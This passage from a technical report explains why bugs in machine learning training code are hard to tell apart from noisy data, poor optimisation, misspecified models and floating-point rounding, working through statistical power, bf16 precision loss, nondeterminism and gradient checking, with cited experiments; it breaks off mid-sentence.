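# Formal verification of machine learning implementations: why noisy data and numerical instability make bugs hard to detect

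## What counts as an implementation error, and what looks like one

Formal verification of a machine learning implementation means giving a computer-checkable proof that the code computes what its developers intended. Most developers instead test the program by running it and looking at the results. Testing works less well for machine learning than for other software, because a system can behave badly even when its code is correct. The data may be noisy, the model may not suit the problem, training may get stuck at poor parameter values, or rounding errors may overwhelm the result. Developers can mistake a bug for any of these problems.

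### How training works

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the search for good values for these numbers. It requires examples and a loss, which is a formula that scores the model's output on an example and gives worse outputs higher scores. For a model that predicts the next word or the class of an image, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer in the data. A model that gave that answer a probability of one half scores ln 2, about 0.69, and a model that gave it a probability of one scores zero.

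The program then computes the gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter, and moves each parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient on all the data at every step would take too long, so the program computes it on a small random batch of examples, called a minibatch. The gradient from any one minibatch is somewhat off, but its average over all possible draws equals the gradient on the full data, so it is an unbiased estimate.

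Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, use a very simple version of this loop. They train a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind today's language models, to read a sequence of 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. Each step draws 256 new sequences, computes the cross-entropy and passes the gradient to Adam, with a learning rate of 0.0001. Adam is a popular refinement of the update rule above that divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its past gradients.

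The random draws come from a generator that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. The seed often fixes the parameters' starting values and the order of the examples, but not always. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026), the seed controls the trainer's random numbers and the sampling of the model's answers, while the order of the training questions never changes. Two correct runs with different seeds end up with different parameters and somewhat different scores.

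### Errors that raise no alarm

An implementation error, or bug, is a difference between what the code computes and what its programmers meant it to compute. Some bugs crash the program, so people notice them. Silent bugs cause no crash and raise no exception, so the program keeps running with wrong results. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) reports that silent bugs in these libraries include incorrect outputs and wrong gradient calculations, and that the lack of any visible failure makes them much harder to find than crashes.

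Ordinary slips can cause implementation errors. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop whose developer forgot the call that clears the old gradients before computing new ones, which made the gradients noisy. Another developer created the optimizer (the code that applies the updates) before transforming the model, so the optimizer had the wrong parameters to update. Andrej Karpathy's guide *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* warns that a misconfigured network usually "will train but silently work a bit worse".

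*Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, defines "bug" more broadly, as any imperfection that makes a system's actual behaviour differ from the required behaviour, whether it is in the data, the learning program or the underlying framework. Under that definition, mislabelled photographs count as a bug. The narrower definition suits this subject better because a proof about code can rule out mistakes in the code but not in the photographs' labels.

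A falling loss is poor evidence that the code is right. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 61 problems, 32 of them silent, that were found by a system Amazon engineers built to check the training of large language models. In one, the framework kept a list of which tokens (words or pieces of words) should count towards the loss, and for the model GLM-5.3-Flash that list left out the token that ends a reply, so training never taught the model to stop. The loss fell as usual because the model could still learn from the rest of every conversation.

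### One symptom, five causes

*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) names four things besides implementation errors that make a machine learning system misbehave: noisy data, non-convex objectives, model misspecification and numerical instability. Any of these, like an implementation error, can make a loss fall for a while and then stop well above where it should end up.

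Noise in the data puts a floor under the loss. The average cross-entropy of any model splits exactly into two parts, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out:

$$\text{loss} = H(Y\mid X) + \text{reducible error}$$

H(Y|X) is the entropy of the answers given the inputs, a measure of how unpredictable the answers remain to someone who knows the inputs perfectly. It depends on the task alone, so no amount of training lowers it. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) works out the floor for a simple kind of label noise, equivalent to replacing a fraction α of the labels with a random pick from K classes:

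$$H = -\left(1-\alpha+\tfrac{\alpha}{K}\right)\log\left(1-\alpha+\tfrac{\alpha}{K}\right) - \tfrac{\alpha(K-1)}{K}\log\tfrac{\alpha}{K}$$

With ten classes and a fifth of the labels replaced at random, the lowest achievable average cross-entropy loss is about 0.87. Even with correct code and a perfect model, the loss will therefore fall from 2.30, the value for random guessing, and level off at 0.87. A developer who doesn't know how many labels are wrong can't know that this is the best possible result.

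The shape of the loss can also slow training. If the loss were convex, like a bowl, small enough downhill steps from anywhere would lead to the bottom. The loss of a neural network is non-convex, with flat stretches and hollows. In Gopalani and Hu's adding task, the loss barely moves between roughly step 50 and step 150, then drops abruptly to its optimum. During the flat stretch, the network gets the first output right, which only requires copying a number, and mostly repeats itself for the rest. Meanwhile, it slowly learns which inputs each output depends on. When Gopalani and Hu strengthened the right connections tenfold from the start, training converged sooner, which is good evidence that this slow learning causes the delay. The implementation has no bug, but at step 100 a developer could not tell from the loss curve alone whether to wait or to start reading code.

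Misspecification, which Selsam and colleagues call "a poor choice of model", means that no setting of the parameters fits the problem. An example is a straight line fitted to the square of the input, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the average squared error as the loss. The best line is flat, at a height of one third, and its loss is 4/45, or about 0.089. Training finds that line and stays there because the true gradient is zero, and more steps or cleaner data won't help.

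Numerical instability comes from storing numbers with a limited number of digits. Gao and Gao studied reinforcement learning, in which a language model generates answers and learns from their scores. The optimizer keeps precise 32-bit weights, but a copy rounded to the 16-bit format bf16 generates the answers. Rounding to the nearest bf16 value discards any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight, and at common learning rates most changes are smaller than that. In a small test on 64 logic puzzles, an unrounded copy's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.84 after one update, while the rounded copy's was only 0.19 after three. Gao and Gao's remedy also produces a bf16 copy, but rounds each weight up or down at random so that the errors average out to zero. In longer runs on the same kind of puzzle, the copy rounded to the nearest value did learn, but it took about 40 steps longer than the randomly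 rounded copy and finished 3.7 points lower. Early on, the model would still appear to have stopped improving.

Whether a framework has a bug when it rounds a model's weights to bf16 before generating answers can't be settled without a written statement of what the developers intended. If they meant "round every weight to the nearest bf16 value", the code is correct. If they meant "generate answers with the model we are training", the code is wrong, because the rounded weights differ from the ones being trained.

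Some errors are plain coding mistakes. Simon (2025), in *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch*, describes training a small two-layer network on a laptop and seeing the loss level off far too early. Simon assumed the settings were wrong and varied the learning rate, its schedule, the size of the hidden layer and more, to no effect. Inspecting the weights finally revealed that one layer was training while the other still had exactly its initial values, despite large gradients. The cause was a bug in PyTorch, the library Simon was using. On Apple's graphics chips, when weights were laid out in memory in a particular way, PyTorch wrote the Adam optimizer's updates to a temporary buffer, where they were lost.

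Faulty hardware belongs on the list too, although Selsam and colleagues leave it out. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) studies hardware faults that a machine's own error detection misses. Such faults can look like harmless numerical noise, and can also make the loss spike, diverge or stop improving.

Simon's first guess was reasonable. Selsam and colleagues argue that the other possible causes are so common that developers often assume one of them is at work when something goes wrong, so a real bug can go unfixed indefinitely. In their example, a user of Theano, a library then almost ten years old, reported a model whose loss kept diverging in the middle of training. The Theano team agreed that an implementation error was the most likely explanation only after various experiments and comparisons with other systems.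 When Selsam and colleagues wrote, nobody had found the error or knew which other models it affected.

### The test oracle problem

A tester who gives a sorting program the list 3, 1, 2 knows that 1, 2, 3 should come out. A test oracle is whatever tells the tester the right answer for a given input. Trained models usually don't have one, because nobody knows in advance what the parameters should be, and people train models largely for tasks where they can't write down a rule that gives the right answers. Testers can measure that a model gets 91% of the labelled examples held back from training right, but they can't tell from this that correct code would have reached 93%.

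The difficulty is older than modern machine learning. Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) gave it a name and is still the usual reference for programs whose correct output a tester cannot easily determine. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) argues that machine learning makes the problem worse, because randomness is part of the design and a system that keeps learning can give different outputs for the same input at different times. One workaround, which the same work traces to Weyuker, is the pseudo-oracle: testers write several programs to the same specification, run them on the same inputs and treat any disagreement as a sign of error.

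Pseudo-oracles have two weaknesses here. Two correct training programs rarely produce exactly the same results, so the tester has to decide how large a difference to treat as an error. Programs can also produce the same results because they share a mistake. Wen and colleagues, who compare training frameworks with the original implementation of each model, concede that their check misses any bug in the original code that the framework reuses.

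The problem is much smaller when each part of a training program is checked separately. The derivative of a known formula at a known point has one correct value. A run that resumes from a saved state should start from exactly that state, and copies of a weight on different machines should stay equal. Jiang and colleagues first expected that checks on training would have to be probabilistic because training is so random. They concluded that the randomness comes largely from checking at too high a level, and that many rules are exact one level below the loss.

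### Specifications and proofs

A specification is an exact rule about what a program must compute. For sorting, it could be that the output is in ascending order and contains the same items as the input. The second condition is needed because a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the first. For their training system Certigrad, Selsam and colleagues required the computed gradients to be unbiased estimates of the true gradients.

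Testing compares a program with its specification only on the inputs that someone thought to try, while a proof covers every input the specification allows. A formal proof is written in a formal logic, so a computer can check each step and people can trust the proof without following the argument. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), which combines a programming language, a language for stating theorems and tools for building proofs. A small part of the proof assistant, the kernel, accepts or rejects the finished proof. If a program doesn't meet its specification, no valid proof exists, and the developer gets stuck at a step that cannot be proved.

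Mislabelled data, a flat stretch in the loss or an unsuitable model can make an error hard to spot from a loss curve, but they don't interfere with the proof, because they don't affect whether the code computes the right gradient. For the developer with the stalled loss, the proof won't get the loss moving again, but it rules out a wrong gradient as the cause.

A proof of correctness rules out implementation errors only if everything it relies on is sound. This trusted base consists of the axioms, the specification, the proof checker, the compiler, any unverified libraries, and the hardware. For example, Selsam and colleagues proved their theorem for real numbers of unlimited precision, but ran the program with floating-point numbers, which are rounded, and an unverified matrix library. Numerical instability therefore remained a possible cause of errors.

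### Two meanings of "verification"

In machine learning, "verification" also refers to proofs about a network after training. The usual example is a robustness proof, which shows that no change to an image below a certain size will alter the network's answer. Such a proof takes the finished parameters as given, however they were produced. The 2019 survey of machine learning testing likewise lists correctness and robustness as separate requirements.

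This report covers proofs about the code rather than the trained network, and either kind of proof can hold without the other. Correct code will produce a fragile network if the data and the loss lead to one. A network from a buggy run may still be provably robust, meaning that small changes to its input never alter its answers, whether those answers are right or wrong.

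## Why noise and rounding hide errors

A developer who suspects a bug can fix it, retrain the model and compare the two scores. One run of each version is rarely enough, because scores also differ between runs of the same correct program. The number of runs needed depends on how large this variation is compared with how much the bug lowers the score.

### How many runs a small bug requires

Suppose that changing the seed spreads a model's accuracy with a standard deviation of s, and that the bug lowers the average accuracy by d. The developer trains n models with the bug and n without it. The difference between the two averages has a standard error, or typical random deviation, of s√(2/n). By the usual convention, a difference counts as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which gives a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between identical programs. For a real bug to pass that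 bar 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting d equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for n gives:

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_a+z_b)^2\,s^2}{d^2}, \qquad z_a = 1.96,\quad z_b = 0.84$$

If accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the bug lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, n is about 98 runs per version, so the developer has to train about 196 models. With one run of each version, the buggy program would score higher than the correct one about 39% of the time. With five runs of each, the test would detect the bug only about 10% of the time.

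Because d is squared, large bugs take far fewer runs to detect. A bug that lowers accuracy by a full point takes about four runs per version, while one that lowers it by 0.1 points takes almost 400. Ten bugs that each lower accuracy by 0.2 points could together lower it by two points, but a developer who fixed any one of them would probably see no improvement.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that someone already suspects a particular piece of code and has a corrected version to compare it with. Results also vary for reasons other than the seed. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, trained a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Repeating one run with the same seed on a different graphics card changed the model's success rate from 52.2% to 48.2%, about as much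 as changing the seed did.

### A sign error that almost vanishes near zero

Testing a single formula against random samples runs into the same difficulty. Selsam and colleagues describe a developer who needs the average value of the log density of a standard normal distribution, when the inputs come from another normal distribution with mean m and variance v. In one dimension, the right answer is:

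$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(v + m^2 + \log 2\pi\right)$$

The developer makes an algebra mistake and programs −m² instead of +m². The first experiment gives disappointing results, and the developer rules out many other explanations before checking the formula against a Monte Carlo estimate, which is an average over random draws.

The wrong formula is too high by exactly m². With v = 1, each draw contributes a value with variance ½ + m², so the average of N draws has a standard error of √((½ + m²)/N). For the bias to equal three standard errors, the check needs:

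$$N = \frac{9\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+m^2\right)}{m^4}$$

Detecting the bug takes 14 draws at m = 1, about 110 at m = 0.5, and about 720,000 at m = 0.05. At m = 0 the two formulas agree, so no number of draws would reveal the bug. A tester who tries only small values of m will probably conclude that the formula is right, even though a large value would expose the bug quickly.

A new network tends to produce small values because developers usually start it with small random weights. Even at small values, the bug reverses the gradient. The derivative with respect to m is −m for the correct formula and +m for the wrong one. A term like this appears in the objective of a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress data into a few random numbers and reconstruct it. Training maximises the term, so the correct version pulls m towards zero and the wrong one pushes it away. At m = 0.05 the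 two gradients differ by only 0.1, which the gradients from the rest of the objective can easily hide. The push gets stronger as m grows, and if the program also uses the wrong formula to report its loss, the growth of m will look like progress.

### Updates that rounding throws away

A computer stores a floating-point number as a fixed number of significant binary digits multiplied by a power of two. The gaps between neighbouring numbers therefore double at every power of two. The bf16 format has eight significant binary digits, which allows 128 evenly spaced values from each power of two up to the next. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where the spacing is 1/64 divided by 128, or about 0.00012. The nearest bf16 values are about 0.01990, 0.02002 and 0.02014.

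Suppose the weight is 0.02002 and the optimizer subtracts 0.000005. The exact result is closer to 0.02002 than to any other bf16 value, so the computer rounds it back to 0.02002. Only an update larger than about 0.00006, half the spacing between bf16 values near this weight, would change it. A thousand updates of 0.000005 in the same direction should shift the weight by 0.005, a quarter of its size, but if the computer rounds after each one, the weight never changes.

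The threshold is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight, depending on where the weight falls between two powers of two. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) gives the exact rule, which compares each update with half the distance to the next value in the direction of the update. The example of 0.02 is realistic: in *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026), half the spacing at the median weight was also about 0.00006, while a typical Adam update was about 0.000001. By the end of the first round of reinforcement learning, only 1.16% of the bf16 weights had changed, compared with 9.21% in fp16, a 16-bit format with three more significant binary digits.

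The usual remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in fp32 and round only the copy used for computing. Updates of 0.000005 then add up in the master copy, and after 13 of them the bf16 weight moves to its next value, so the updates are delayed but not lost. In the reinforcement learning runs that Gao and Gao studied, which had a master copy, the rounded weights lagged 50 to 150 steps behind it. Training frameworks check for a mismatch between the model being trained and the one generating answers, but both models in that check use the rounded weights. The average gap it measured, as a log ratio of probabilities per token, stayed near 0.01. The gap between the master copy and the rounded copy, which no framework measured, grew to between 0.10 and 0.45.

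Without a master copy, the small updates are permanently lost. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) identified this as the main obstacle to training entirely in 16 bits. It proposed rounding at random, or Kahan summation, which stores the part of each update that rounding removed and adds it to the next. Six years later, Singh examined 12 public codebases for training robot-control models. In four of them, a default or documented recipe trained full weight matrices in bf16 with no master copy.

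To measure the damage, Singh fine-tuned the SmolVLA model with all its trainable weights in bf16. At the default learning rate, 79% to 99% of the weights did not change in each step that Singh checked. The loss still fell to 0.30, compared with 0.26 with an fp32 copy, but the robot's success rate was only 55.2%, compared with 69.5% with the copy. A developer watching the loss would have had little reason to suspect such a large problem. After reading the code, Singh had first marked SmolVLA's default as safe, and discovered only by running it that the program accepts a request for fp32 weights but ignores it.

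### Sums that depend on their order

Because the computer rounds after every addition, the order of a sum can change its result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16, where the next value above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 gives a total of 1, because each small number is rounded away when it is added. In fp32, both orders give the same result for these three numbers, though not for every sum.

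Graphics chips add thousands of numbers at once by splitting the sum into parts. A GPU kernel is the code that runs a single operation on such a chip, and different kernels split the same sum differently. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that software libraries choose among many kernels according to chip type and matrix shape. One chip will usually repeat its own results exactly, but another type of chip is not guaranteed to match them.

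A tester comparing two programs therefore has to measure how much correct programs differ from each other, which is the noise floor, and ignore any smaller difference. The test misses any bug whose effect is below that floor.

These small differences can grow. Yuan and colleagues had language models answer questions by always choosing the most probable next token, which in theory gives the same answer every time. They varied only the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and how many questions the model processed together, in 12 combinations. Across these, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of mathematics competition problems had a standard deviation of about 9 points in bf16 and zero in fp32. The variation arose when two tokens were nearly tied. In one example, the model gave "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, but under another set-up "know" was ahead. Once one token differed,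 the rest of the answer could change too.

### The limit on checking a gradient

Developers can check a gradient without knowing how the program computed it. They move one parameter x up and down by a small step h, measure the loss f each time and calculate the slope:

$$\frac{f(x+h)-f(x-h)}{2h}$$

This is a central finite difference, and it has two sources of error. The loss is curved, so the slope across a wide interval differs from the slope at its centre. A Taylor expansion shows that this error is about h²|f‴|/6, where f‴ is the third derivative. A smaller step reduces it, but then the two losses become almost equal, and subtracting them leaves mostly rounding error. If each loss has a relative error of up to u, the rounding error in the slope can reach about u|f|/h. The total is:

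$$E(h) \approx \frac{|f'''|}{6}\,h^2 + \frac{u\,|f|}{h}$$

Setting the derivative of E to zero gives a best step of h = (3u|f|/|f‴|)^(1/3), where u is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error from rounding a single number. If f and f‴ are both about 1, the error at that step is about u^(2/3).

| Format | Unit roundoff u | Best step, about u^(1/3) | Smallest error, about u^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
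| fp64 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.000005 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| fp32 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.004 | 0.000015 |
| bf16 | 0.004 | 0.16 | 0.025 |

If the true gradient is also about 1, a bug that makes the computed gradient 1% too large is obvious in fp32, but in bf16 the check's own error is more than twice as large as the error from the bug.

Real checks are usually less accurate than these ideal figures. *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Mikulski and Uhl, 2026) points out that the best step size depends on the function, and that for a neural network it shifts during training. The same error also matters more when the gradient is small. If the loss is 2 and its third derivative is 1, the best fp32 check is off by about 0.000025, or a quarter of a gradient of 0.0001.

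Trying many step sizes helps. *From Inverse Problems to Adjoint Gradients* (2026), a tutorial on gradients for physical simulations, recommends plotting the disagreement between the two gradients against the step size. If the program's gradient is correct, the curve is V-shaped, with a minimum of roughly 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁰ in fp64. If the gradient is badly wrong, the curve flattens out at a high value. A 1% error would flatten it at about 0.01, which stands out only if the number format allows the correct curve to go much lower.

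### Why engineers blame the settings first

With so many possible causes and such weak evidence, engineers have to decide where to look. Bayes' rule describes how the evidence should change their minds:

$$\frac{P(\text{bug}\mid\text{stall})}{P(\text{no bug}\mid\text{stall})} = \frac{P(\text{bug})}{P(\text{no bug})}\times\frac{P(\text{stall}\mid\text{bug})}{P(\text{stall}\mid\text{no bug})}$$

The last fraction measures how strongly a stalled loss is evidence of a bug. If bad data and poor settings make a loss stall about as often as bugs do, the fraction is close to 1, and the stall should barely change the engineer's estimate of the probability of a bug.

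Suppose an engineer's experience suggests that 50% of stalled runs come from poor settings such as the learning rate, 40% from the data or the choice of model, and 10% from bugs. (These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.) It is sensible to try new settings first, because they are the most likely cause and testing them requires only more runs. Assume that a round of tuning fixes a settings problem 70% of the time and never fixes anything else. If it fails, the probability of a bug rises from 10% to only 15%. If the engineer then works on the data and the model, with the same chance of fixing a problem there, and fails again, the probability rises to 27%. Another failed round of tuning raises it to 38%. The engineer has reasoned correctly at each step, and after three failures the code is still more likely to be right than wrong.

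Those rounds can take a long time. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes spending a couple of months on other ideas before finding mistakes in how the code rescaled rewards and image data. The network that took in the image data had been predicting accurately, so there was no sign of these mistakes. In *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings* (2021), Clemens Winter recounts spending over a month on a severe loss of performance caused by one input the code had failed to rescale.

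An engineer can also stop looking for the cause too early. If new settings offset part of the bug's damage, the score improves and the engineer reasonably concludes that the old settings were at fault. This mistake makes bugs seem rarer than they are, which skews the engineer's next estimate of how likely a bug is.

Some experts advise the opposite order. Achiam (2018), in OpenAI's *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, tells newcomers to reinforcement learning that if their program doesn't work, they should "assume there's a bug" and search hard for it before adjusting the settings. Bayes' rule supports this advice when, as Achiam assumes, the newcomer has just written the code, is testing it on an easy task and is using settings close to those in published work. Other people have already shown that the method and settings work, so a bug is the most likely explanation. By the same rule,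 the settings are the more likely cause when the code is old and widely used and the task is new, but a bug can survive for years under those conditions.

### How training adapts around a bug

In most software, a wrong component produces wrong output. Training can hide the error because it adjusts all the parameters together to lower the loss, so the parts that work can make up for one that doesn't. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) gives an example in its chapter *Practical Methodology*. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights and then adds numbers called biases. If a programmer mistakenly updates the biases by subtracting the learning rate without multiplying it by the gradient, the biases fall by the same amount at every step, whatever the data.

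In a single unit that computes wx + b, trained with a learning rate of 0.0001, the bug lowers b by 1 over 10,000 steps. If the inputs x are between 0.9 and 1.1 and training raises w by 1 in response, the output is wrong by at most 0.1. The loss can keep falling because the correct updates to w reduce it by more than the bug increases it. If the inputs ranged from −1 to 1, raising w wouldn't make up for the drop in b, and the bug would be much easier to notice.

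The optimizer can hide a bug too. Because Adam scales each step by the size of past gradients, a bug that doubles every gradient leaves the steps almost unchanged. Under plain gradient descent, the same bug would act like a doubled learning rate, and an engineer could compensate for it by halving the learning rate.

Networks can even learn from gradients that are wrong by design. In ordinary training, the program computes the gradient by passing an error signal backwards through the network's own weights. Feedback alignment uses fixed random weights for this backward pass instead. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning* (2018) found that such methods did well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but significantly worse than training with correct gradients on the harder image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A developer who made this change by accident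 and tested it only on MNIST could easily conclude that the code was right. In *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?*, more than half of the programs with deliberately planted bugs showed no observable error.

### When bugs are easier to see

Much of this difficulty comes from judging a program by its final score, though a large enough error is obvious even there. When Singh fine-tuned a larger robot model at a tenth of its default learning rate, two runs of each setup were enough to show the difference. The model succeeded in 5.1% of attempts under the bf16 recipe and 80.9% with an fp32 master copy.

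Exact checks on small parts avoid the noise. Singh found the lost updates by copying the weights before a step and counting how many were identical afterwards. This required no statistics and revealed the problem while the loss was still falling.

Developers can also remove most of the noise by giving two programs the same seed, starting weights and data. If the two programs' scores then have a correlation of ρ, the required number of runs is multiplied by 1 − ρ. At a correlation of 0.99, one pair of runs is enough where independent runs would require 98 pairs.

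*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training large models on many GPUs. When the software split a model across GPUs, it selected the wrong vectors to represent some input tokens. The loss took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to drift 3% away from that of a correct program. The paper's checking tool, also called TTrace, found the bug in 54 seconds by comparing the numbers inside the two programs after a single step.

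TTrace estimates how much difference rounding alone would cause by running the correct program twice, the second time with its inputs changed by about as much as rounding would change them. In the cases that Jiang, Fu and colleagues plotted, rounding produced relative differences about the size of the spacing between bf16 numbers near 1, while bugs produced differences about 100 times larger. The bug that produced wrong token vectors had its clearest effect in the first few layers, and the later, correct layers removed much of the error, so comparing only the final outputs would have been less sensitive.

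The benefit of a shared seed fades as training continues. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the starting weights produces a vastly different final model. Rounding differences between two correct programs can have the same effect, so comparing them works best in the first few steps, which is also when some bugs are hardest to detect. For the sign error at m = 0.05, the right and wrong formulas differ by 0.0025, about a third of the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers near the answer. In fp32, a direct comparison with a correct formula would expose the error at once.

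## Experiments that measure training noise or plant faults

Several groups have trained the same model many times to measure how much correct runs differ. Others have started from a known hardware or code fault and recorded its effect on training.

### The same program, run many times

In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier 16 times on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Every run used the same type of graphics card, software, starting weights and random seeds. Overall accuracy still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, and accuracy on photographs of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%.

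Pham and colleagues trace differences between training runs to the libraries that the training code uses. Parallel workers can deliver the training data in a different order each time. The library also times several ways of computing each operation and keeps the fastest, which may change from run to run. GPU threads add numbers in whatever order they finish.

With fixed seeds, the largest gap Pham and colleagues found between the best and worst runs was 2.9 points. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 16 runs are typically about 3.5 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation here was probably about 0.8 points. That equals the improvement another paper had reported over the same network. Of 901 researchers and practitioners surveyed, 83.8% were unaware or unsure that libraries cause any such variation.

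Fixing the random seed removes little of the variation between training runs. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) compared 50 runs with one seed to 50 with different seeds and found that nondeterministic GPU calculations alone accounted for 74% to 87% of the standard deviation. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) reviews later studies, which found that different sources of randomness have similar effects and that controlling only one does little to reduce the total variation. Training magnifies small differences, so one remaining source can produce most of the variation.

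Models with similar accuracy can also make different predictions. In several setups in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.3 points, but pairs of models disagreed on 5.5% to 24.9% of their predictions.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each, on five tasks. Changing which examples the model trained and was tested on caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and repeating the automatic hyperparameter search caused about as much as changing the weights. The total variation was about as large as the gap between successive published records. A developer looking for a bug can avoid the largest source by using the same data for both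 versions of the program, but retuning the hyperparameters after a fix adds new variation.

The loss varies much less between runs in language model pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Altenbernd and colleagues trained a model with 60 million parameters from 12 sets of starting weights. After 10,000 steps, the loss was 3.50 ± 0.002. Three runs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters gave 3.26 ± 0.001. If 0.002 is the standard deviation, the sample-size formula above gives about three runs per version to detect a bug that raises the loss by 0.005.

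Accuracy varies more after fine-tuning, a shorter second stage of training on a particular task. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B twice on each task, changing only the order of the data. The two runs scored 90.8% and 89.5% on a reading test, 83.8% and 86.3% on science questions, and 37.2% and 38.8% on mathematics. The two mathematics models gave different answers to 57% of the questions. Two runs per task are too few to estimate a standard deviation, but a bug that lowered accuracy by one or two points could easily go unnoticed.

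The outputs of finished models vary too, as Yuan and colleagues' tests showed. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines published an experiment in which, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs. The main cause is the load on the server, which groups requests from different users into batches. Batch size changes how GPU kernels carry out the calculation, and therefore how they round. With kernels that calculate the same way for every batch size, all 1,000 outputs matched. Morph, which sells code-editing models, says this takes about 34% more computation. A common explanation for the variation was that GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order, but Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines' objection that a typical pass through a language model usually contains no operation that adds numbers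 in order of arrival.

### When coding details matter more than the algorithm

A developer who reimplements a published method and gets a lower score may have made a mistake, or the paper may have left something out. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues measured how much such omissions matter for two reinforcement learning algorithms, TRPO and its successor PPO, in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020). Both limit how far each update can change the model's behaviour. PPO does this by clipping, which stops the program from pushing an action's probability further once it has moved too far from its old value.

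PPO's standard code also contained nine changes that its paper left out or barely mentioned, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate during training. Engstrom and colleagues trained both algorithms to control simulated robots, with and without such changes. Each number below is the average reward of at least 80 trained models.

| Program | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
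| PPO with extras | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extras | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without extras | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

The extras raised the reward by between 9% and 76%. With them, PPO did slightly better than TRPO on two tasks and clearly worse on the third. The gap on the third task is partly due to an uneven comparison, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of extras for TRPO but took PPO's from the standard code. Still, the results give little support to the belief that clipping explained PPO's success, since a version with extras but no clipping scored higher than PPO without extras on all three tasks.

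Programmers added the extras on purpose, so they are not bugs. But without a complete specification, nobody can say whether a new version that lacks one of them is wrong. Engstrom et al. also thank a colleague for finding an ordinary bug in their first implementation of the two algorithms.

Some implementation details have a right answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes a task that ends because the robot falls over from one that a time limit cuts short. After a fall, the future reward is zero. After a time limit, the robot could have carried on, so the program should add its estimate of the reward still to come. Suppose a robot would keep earning 1 point per step, and the program discounts each later step by 1%. The reward from that point on is worth 100, but a program that treats the time limit as a fall records a value of 1. The program then trains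 on a wrong value at every time limit without crashing.

### Two programs that should agree

Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses two programs. An inference engine generates answers quickly, and a training engine recomputes each token's probability and calculates the gradient. Gao and Gao's gap came from differing weights, but here both engines load the same weights and assign different probabilities because they round differently.

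Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, explain why this biases the gradient. Let π(y) be the training engine's probability for an answer y, μ(y) the inference engine's, and R(y) the answer's score. The algorithm calls for the average on the left, but the program computes the one on the right:

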